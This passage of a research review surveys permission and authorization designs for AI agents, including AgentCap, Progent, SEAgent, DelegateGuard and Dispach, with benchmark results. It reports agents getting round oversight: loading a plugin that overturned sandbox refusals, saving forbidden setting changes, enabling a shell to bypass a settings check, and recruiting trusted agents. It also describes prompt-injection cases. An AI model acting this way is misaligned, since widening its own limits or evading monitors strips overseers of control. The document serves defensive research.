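Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents. They compare six places where a system can check a call. Checks in each place miss different things.

| Place | What the check can examine | Main weakness |
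|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls can take another route |
| In the runtime | Steps of the whole task | Tied to one framework |
| Around a tool | Arguments | Misses hidden side effects |
| At a tool server or gateway | Resource and access token | May not know the task |
| Sandbox | Files, network and programs | Can't judge an email or payment |
| In the service itself | Resource and operation | Often knows only whose token it is |

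Checks close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks close to the resource, which often lack the information to determine why the agent made a request. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together. Their claim that the confused deputy "cannot arise" under object capabilities is too strong, given the attacks that Rajani and colleagues describe.

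A restriction can also disappear between checks. In an example from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then gives the agent a token that simply allows it to send mail. The mail service checks the token correctly and would deliver any message to anyone. Let P be the policy the user approved and M(P) the tokens and checks that implement it. If E(M(P)) is the set of effects they allow and α translates those effects into the policy's terms, then the system preserves the restrictions only if

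α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. Sending the summary to Bob is in the set on the left but not in the one on the right. The service has to check the recipient and the content, or something before it must.

Some limits also apply to a whole task, not a single call. If a user wants one item and the agent permits two helpers to buy one each, both can obey their limits and the user still gets two. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which a helper reserves the purchase before making it. ScopeGate's ceiling on each payment has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit the total. Similarly, no mechanism that Surapani and colleagues reviewed limited what an agent could learn by combining information from several permitted tools.

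Zhou and Zhang also distinguish between choosing within a permission and expanding it. If the user has allowed the agent to write to a partner company's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob is a request for a new permission, which only the user or someone the user has authorized can give. An agent's runtime should apply the same distinction to overseers, letting the agent use what it reads to work within its limits but never as grounds for changing them.

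### When the agent itself changes

Someone who authorizes an agent approves a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, and that combination can change. Surapani and colleagues call gradual changes to the tools "tool-set drift". An agent approved to read a calendar might later gain access to email or payments without anyone reviewing the original decision. A tool can also change while its name and arguments stay the same, for example if its developer makes it forward data to another company.

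Agents can change themselves after approval by installing plugins, connecting to new tool servers, editing their own prompts or starting unlisted helpers, so the approval no longer matches the agent that is running. A prompt injection that leads an agent to extend itself is especially dangerous because it can expand what the agent is able to do for the rest of the session.

*When Answering Is Administering* found that DeepSeek Harness, a runtime from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let a model replace the code that decided on its requests to leave the sandbox. The model could write a plugin and load it during a task. The runtime restricted what plugins could use, but it gave them write access to the live approval service and had no check to stop them from changing the decision code. In the researchers' test, a request that the service had refused went through after such a plugin loaded. Such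 requests still went through after the plugin stopped, and the service no longer recorded them. When the researchers made the service read-only to plugins, loading the plugin no longer overturned the refusal, and a benign plugin still worked.

Surapani and colleagues propose tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone authorized the agent again. This would catch a new plugin, but it would also require a new approval whenever the agent saved a harmless note to memory, which can happen many times during one task. They also suggest requiring approval only after significant changes, or allowing agents to extend themselves only inside controlled sandboxes.

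Fingerprints are probably most useful for the parts that determine an agent's authority, such as its tools, plugins and permission settings. If a runtime outside the model enforces permissions, an agent that rewrites its prompt may behave differently but gains no new rights. Installing a tool can add rights immediately, so the runtime should block a new tool until someone authorized to change the agent's permissions approves it.

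## Controlled tests of permission designs

Controlled tests measure how much difference a permission check makes by giving an agent the same tasks with and without it. An audit can find a missing check but can't measure its effect. Most of the controlled tests involve payments, messages and private data, but one involves an agent's own limits.

### Prohibiting a change and refusing it

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* describes tests of Dispach, a runtime whose agents can change their own settings with a tool that saves changes without asking the user. The researchers compared a prompt that forbids an agent to widen its limits with a tool that refuses such changes.

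Dispach has three classes of settings. The agent may change the first class, which determines what it can do, such as its tools, schedule and model. It may not change the second, which determines where it may act and who can reach it, or the third, which controls the checks themselves.

At the time of the tests, the protection covered six settings. Four limit where the agent acts and who can reach it: the directories it may write to, the people who may message it, the network address of its interface, and the source of the token that callers must present to that interface. The other two are the list of forbidden commands and the switch that restricts writing after the agent has read untrusted material.

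The tool rejects a change to the switch only if it would turn the protection off. For the other five settings, it rejects every new value, even one that would tighten the limit, because it can't always distinguish a narrower value from a wider one. It also rejects the owner's requests because it can't distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. To widen the limits, the owner has to edit the file directly, which keeps policy changes out of the conversation.

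The researchers wrote eighteen requests, none of which contained an attack. Six described a goal that the agent could reach most quickly by changing a protected setting, such as making its interface available to a laptop on the same wifi. Six named the protected change outright, and six asked for legitimate changes that should succeed. The main model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, received each request six times under most conditions. The researchers checked the saved file rather than rely on the model's reply. The table shows how many times the agent saved a protected change.

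| Protection | Request described a goal | Request named the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the six settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the six effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Refusal by the tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only against requests phrased in similar terms. The model apparently compared the wording of the request with that of the prohibition, without evaluating the change's effect. Using both prompts helped, but some changes still got through. A developer who tested a prompt only with requests that shared its vocabulary would think it worked perfectly.

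The tool's refusals stopped every protected change. In two versions of this test, with GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Llama model, the agents attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. In a short pilot, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved a protected change in 13 of 22 cases without the check. With it, they attempted one in 15 of 24 cases and saved none. These zeros would mean little if the models had attempted no changes. In a separate test of another Dispach safeguard, six hostile web pages caused no harmful writes, but the model never attempted one, so the result is no evidence of whether the safeguard works.

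These figures don't show how often agents widen their limits in ordinary use. Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings, because in early trials the model otherwise changed nothing. The original incident, in which an agent gave itself access to a home directory, did not recur in 24 attempts to reproduce it. The 36 cases in each cell come from only six requests, and a fault in Dispach put messages in the wrong order after the first tool call, so the exact rates may change in a new test. But the refusals don't depend on the model's behaviour, because they come from ordinary code.

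A bigger weakness is that the check exists only in the settings tool. An agent with a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, can rewrite the settings file directly. Dispach also lets the agent enable a shell, because it treats this as a change to what the agent can do. When the researchers asked an agent to stop its commands from being denied, it enabled a shell in all five valid runs. The check thus fails Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke it. A deployment can rely on the check only if the agent has no shell. It would be safer to store the settings where the agent's account can't write.

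### A signed token for every call

AgentCap puts a check in front of every tool. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, decides whether to allow the call and, if so, issues a signed token for it. A separate gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool. *AgentCap* writes the token as

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩.

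The token contains its own ID (j) and specifies the agent (u), the action (a), the resource (r), the declared purpose (i) and the session (s). It also records the agent's trust score (θ), its issue and expiry times (q and e), and the number of calls allowed (b). P lists other rights the agent must already hold, G lists groups of rights that it may not combine, and ρ points to the audit record of the decision. The signature prevents anyone from altering these fields. The gateway also checks whether the token has expired, has been revoked or has no calls left, and whether the agent and its request match the token.

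The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in a sandbox as a result of earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested right is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Sensitive arguments have an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose for this right.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session.
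7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

A sample banking policy limits a payment token to one call within 30 seconds. To get the token, the agent must have a trust score of at least 0.8, already hold a token for reading the balance, and declare that it is paying a bill or sending a payment. The model supplies this purpose, so the declaration is not evidence of good behaviour, but it prevents the agent from using the token for something else.

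The condition on sensitive arguments addresses the copying attack in the region calculus. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain data fields as trusted, and free text from documents or tools as untrusted. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap refuses the call. If the recipient also appears in the user's request, the payment can proceed. This is less strict than full provenance tracking. If the user's request names two suppliers, injected text could still influence which one the agent pays, because both names have a trusted source.

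When an agent delegates work in AgentCap, the gateway checks every token in the chain back to the one the policy engine issued. It verifies each signature, confirms that no step widened the rights, and refuses the call if any token has been revoked. Agents can message each other without granting any rights, and tokens don't work in other sessions. In controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated rights or reuse them elsewhere.

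### How the trust score works

AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score t after an anomaly, which is either a refused request or a completed call that the surrounding system labels suspicious. With the default settings, the new score is

t′ = 0.7t after an anomaly

t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t) after a normal outcome.

An agent starts at 0.8, so three anomalies in a row give

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

0.56 × 0.7 = 0.392

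0.392 × 0.7 ≈ 0.274.

The agent loses write access after the second anomaly. After the third, its score is below 0.3, so AgentCap revokes all its tokens and puts it in a sandbox. Across the 23 configurations tested, this took between one and ten anomalies.

The score recovers slowly. Under the sample banking policy, a single anomaly would stop an agent from making payments until it had 79 normal outcomes. An honest request that the policy refuses counts as an anomaly, so this could easily disrupt useful work. The score also doesn't protect against an attack that succeeds on the first attempt without looking suspicious.

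An agent can also raise its own score by making harmless calls. Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that evidence an agent can produce itself may determine which of its permitted rights are active, but must never raise the upper limit on those rights. AgentCap follows this rule, because a high score satisfies one condition for a token but does not expand the rights the policy permits.

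### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) simulates banking, travel booking, Slack messaging and office work. It has 97 clean tasks and 949 cases in which a tool returns injected text. InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) has 1,054 attacked cases, in which the attacker tries to get the agent either to use a harmful tool or to collect private data and email it out. The researchers also made 51 clean tasks from InjecAgent's material.

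| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Loss in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These are large reductions with modest drawbacks, and each check added less than a fifth of a millisecond. But the researchers ran each condition only once. On AgentDojo, the losses of 3.1 and 7.2 points amount to three and seven tasks out of 97, so another run could reverse their order.

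The policies had gaps, even though no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded. Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o asked only for a misleading written answer, which a check on tools can't prevent. The others used tool arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled. The researchers finalized the policies before the runs, so the same gaps were presumably present when they tested GPT-5.4. A better attack might still succeed, as might the same attacks on another model.

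AgentCap enforces whatever policy it receives, and the researchers wrote these policies by hand with access to the benchmark's tools and user tasks. A company would have to write policies for its own tools without knowing every future task. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for mistakes before deployment. In a customer service policy, it detected that no agent could ever obtain the right to delete a customer, because the prerequisites conflicted with the forbidden combinations. It can also detect sets of rights that would let an agent read sensitive data and send it out. It can't check whether a source that the policy's author marked as trusted is trustworthy.

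### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is an influential forerunner of AgentCap. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools or instruct the first. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

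CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's, they don't grant access. They are closer to the provenance labels in the region calculus. The separate planner also handles part of the branch problem, because injected text can't add a step to an existing plan.

Injected text can still change the values that the plan uses. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The plan was correct, but an attacker had replaced the ID by adding text to the message, so the agent gave the wrong person access. The agent had permission to grant access, and no check confirmed whose ID it was using.

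CaMeL's labels could have shown that the ID came from the message, but the daughter's real ID also came from the message, where the user had told the agent to look. A policy that refused all IDs from messages would have blocked the honest request too. The same tradeoff would apply to AgentCap. The best fix is to take the ID from a trusted contact list, or to show the owner the name attached to the ID before opening the door.

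Later work has tried to make CaMeL easier to verify. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python that still has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify plans in advance. CaMeL also requires developers to rebuild the agent around two models, whereas they can add AgentCap to an existing agent.

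### Letting a model write the rules

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, so people don't have to write a policy by hand for each task. Ordinary software then checks each tool call, applying prohibitions first and refusing anything that no rule allows.

The agent often learns what it needs only after it starts. If a user asks it to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the first rules can allow only a search for that email. The model therefore proposes new rules as information arrives, and injected text may influence these proposals. Progent compares the old policy P with the new policy P′ using a solver, a program that decides whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically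 only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. *When Answering Is Administering* states the same condition in terms of what the rules block. Progent also lets an administrator set fixed rules that neither the task's rules nor later updates can override. Such a rule could forbid every change to the agent's own settings.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. That test automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user. Progent's formal guarantee therefore provided little protection, and the low rate depended mainly on the model writing sensible rules. The rate was 2.5% with only the initial rules and zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would see few requests.

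Shi and colleagues report that Progent hardly affected the agent's ordinary work. But when the AgentCap researchers tested it with GPT-4o, the agent completed 66 of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks with Progent, 76 with AgentCap and 79 with neither. Progent's rules often allowed only the arguments that the model had anticipated. The comparison favours AgentCap because people had written its policies for the benchmark, while Progent's were generated automatically. Still, the results suggest that generated rules may prevent more useful work than Progent's own tests indicate.

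### Labels and forbidden paths

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to agents. An administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases also get labels. SEAgent records how information moves between them during a task and checks this path against its rules before each tool call. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write if unfiltered outside information has reached the agent.

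An agent can get around its own permissions by asking another agent to act for it. In one demonstration, a web browsing agent from an unverified source lacked permission to unlock the front door, so it asked a trusted agent that had it. Without SEAgent, the trusted agent obeyed because nothing checked where the request came from. SEAgent blocked the call because the request originated with an unverified agent.

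SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero and stopped every attack on InjecAgent. But Ji and colleagues measured its effect on useful work with other benchmarks. On one, API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks. These results don't show how many of AgentDojo's attack-free tasks it would block. The number could be high, because office work often involves reading an outside message and then acting on it.

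Both mistakes on API-Bank happened when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let an attacker's text through. Asking the user before the booking would be better.

SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, while AgentCap and Progent block every call unless a rule permits it. Blocking by default is much safer for protecting overseers. If a developer mislabels a new tool that edits the monitor's settings, SEAgent may let the agent use it. SEAgent also lets a user grant a permanent exception when prompted, which carries the same risks as "always allow".

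The results don't favour either tradition. AgentCap, which uses capabilities, and SEAgent, which uses central labels, each reached zero in some tests. The researchers used different models, policies and measures of useful work, so a difference of a few points between the systems means very little.

### Delegated and revoked rights

The advantages of capabilities are easier to see when agents delegate work. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with DelegateGuard, the capability system that leaked secrets through public code-review comments. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, what the holder may do with the data and where it may be sent. An agent can pass on a grant with fewer of these rights but not more. DelegateGuard can narrow a helper's rights more precisely than AgentCap, which keeps the action and resource unchanged at each step.

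In one test, two small open models each read injected text in 45 cases. They proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked it every time. In a longer test, where agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked from 38 of 45 to 9. Those nine were all of the attacked code-review runs. The agents completed all 45 unattacked tasks.

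A plain list of permitted destinations did equally well at preventing leaks in a similar test with scripted agents, but it failed in two other situations. After a user cancelled a task, a helper could still send its output because the destination remained on the list. A helper could also send the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten of these actions, which the list had allowed. Revoking permissions quickly is valuable to an overseer because a monitor that detects a problem must be able to stop every helper the agent has started.

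DelegateGuard also depends heavily on the initial grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Other mistakes, such as leaving out the right to send data, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Users would notice an overly narrow grant within minutes, but an overly broad one may cause no trouble until someone exploits it.

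### Choosing rights before a task starts

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could choose suitable permissions from a task description. The test used 600 task descriptions from a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions the task needed. A small language model learned from 500 and predicted the permissions for the other 100.

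Noyan weighted each permission 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed an average of 27.9% of this total, and adding the model's prediction raised the figure to 84.4%. This supports the view that assigning permissions by role gives agents too many, since most tasks need only a small part of what the role allows.

However, the measure counts the removal of a necessary permission as a gain. The model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and adding the department limits raised this to 23%. Before the test, Noyan had required a rate below 10% and a precision of at least 0.90 for use in a company. No version met both requirements. No agent carried out the tasks, so the test doesn't show how an agent would respond to a missing permission. A runtime could ask a person for the permission, but this would interrupt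 more than a fifth of tasks.

Noyan also tried rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules had no effect when applied after the model's prediction. Without the prediction, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. Noyan concludes that a runtime should enforce such rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, not before the task starts.

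Another way to limit rights is to hide dangerous tools until the agent needs them. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a runtime that shows the agent a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and a trusted step has authorized its use. Across seven models, this reduced the rate of high-risk calls under prompt injection from 25% to zero, and the agents still completed all the tasks that needed such tools. The protection fails if injected text can forge the authorization. The same design could hide a tool for changing an overseer's settings until an administrator has signed in through a separate program.

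### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo and InjecAgent mainly measure whether an attacker can cause a payment, a message, a physical action or a data leak. Neither has a category for attacks that change a monitor, an approval setting or a policy file. A system can therefore have an attack success rate of zero on both without being tested against the attacks that matter most for overseers.

The defences also depend on their own checks being safe. AgentCap's researchers trust its policy engine, gateway and signing keys, and Tran-Truong and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter DelegateGuard or go around it. These assumptions are reasonable for testing a policy, but a test of overseers needs to check whether an agent can alter its overseer. Zhang and Zhang's proof that an agent can't exceed a fixed limit on its rights holds only if the monitor is outside the agent's control. They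 recommend that changes to approval rules, sandboxes, verifiers and logs go through a separate process that the agent can't reach with its ordinary rights. Their paper contains no measurements.

Changes to an overseer are also harder to detect than a payment to the wrong account. An agent may widen its limits during one task and cause harm only in a later one. In Dispach, for example, new settings took effect at the next start. A benchmark that measured only the current task's outcome would record no attack. The Copilot flaw would be a good test case because the important event was the change to the approval setting, whatever the agent did afterwards.

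A better benchmark would give agents ordinary work in an environment that also contains their settings, logs and test results. After each task, it would compare these with their original state and record any failed attempts to change them. It should include files that affect an overseer indirectly, such as the maintenance list that could silence the office monitor. Dispach's tests are a good start, but they cover only one kind of overseer and one tool.

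### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of the attacks in these benchmarks were written before the defences and aren't adapted to them. Zero successes in AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases would suggest a true success rate below about 0.3% if those cases were a random sample of real attacks, but real attackers look for what a defence misses.

Ji and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence defeated both automatic detectors and language models used as guards. Adaptation helps less against systems like AgentCap, because persuasive text can't change a fixed rule. An attacker can still search for a parameter that the policy doesn't protect, a field without a label, or a permitted destination that outsiders can read.

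DelegateGuard's failure rate depended heavily on the choice of attacks. It let through 3 of the 26 attacks described earlier, or about 12%. Tran-Truong and colleagues then tested the same defence with 84 attacks on other tasks in which the agent could post where outsiders could read. More of these attacks aimed at the defence's weakness, and 36 of the 84 succeeded, or 43%.

The results from Iyer and Suresh Babu have a similar limitation. Without the full protection, all seven models had the same 25% rate because the simpler comparison method exposed the dangerous tool too early in 20 of the 80 tasks, and the models called it whenever it was available. The rate therefore measures how often the researchers included such tasks, and is weak evidence of how often an attacker would find one.

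A direct search for gaps is more informative than another thousand standard injections when a defence is made of fixed rules. Without using a model, the Dispach researchers tried seventeen changes designed to get around their check. The tool refused nine and saved eight, but none of the eight widened a limit. They also wrote requests meant to push GPT-5.6 Luna into finding another route. Without the check, the model saved a protected change in 31 of 51 cases. With it, the model tried in 33 of 98 cases and saved none. The only way they found around the check was the shell.
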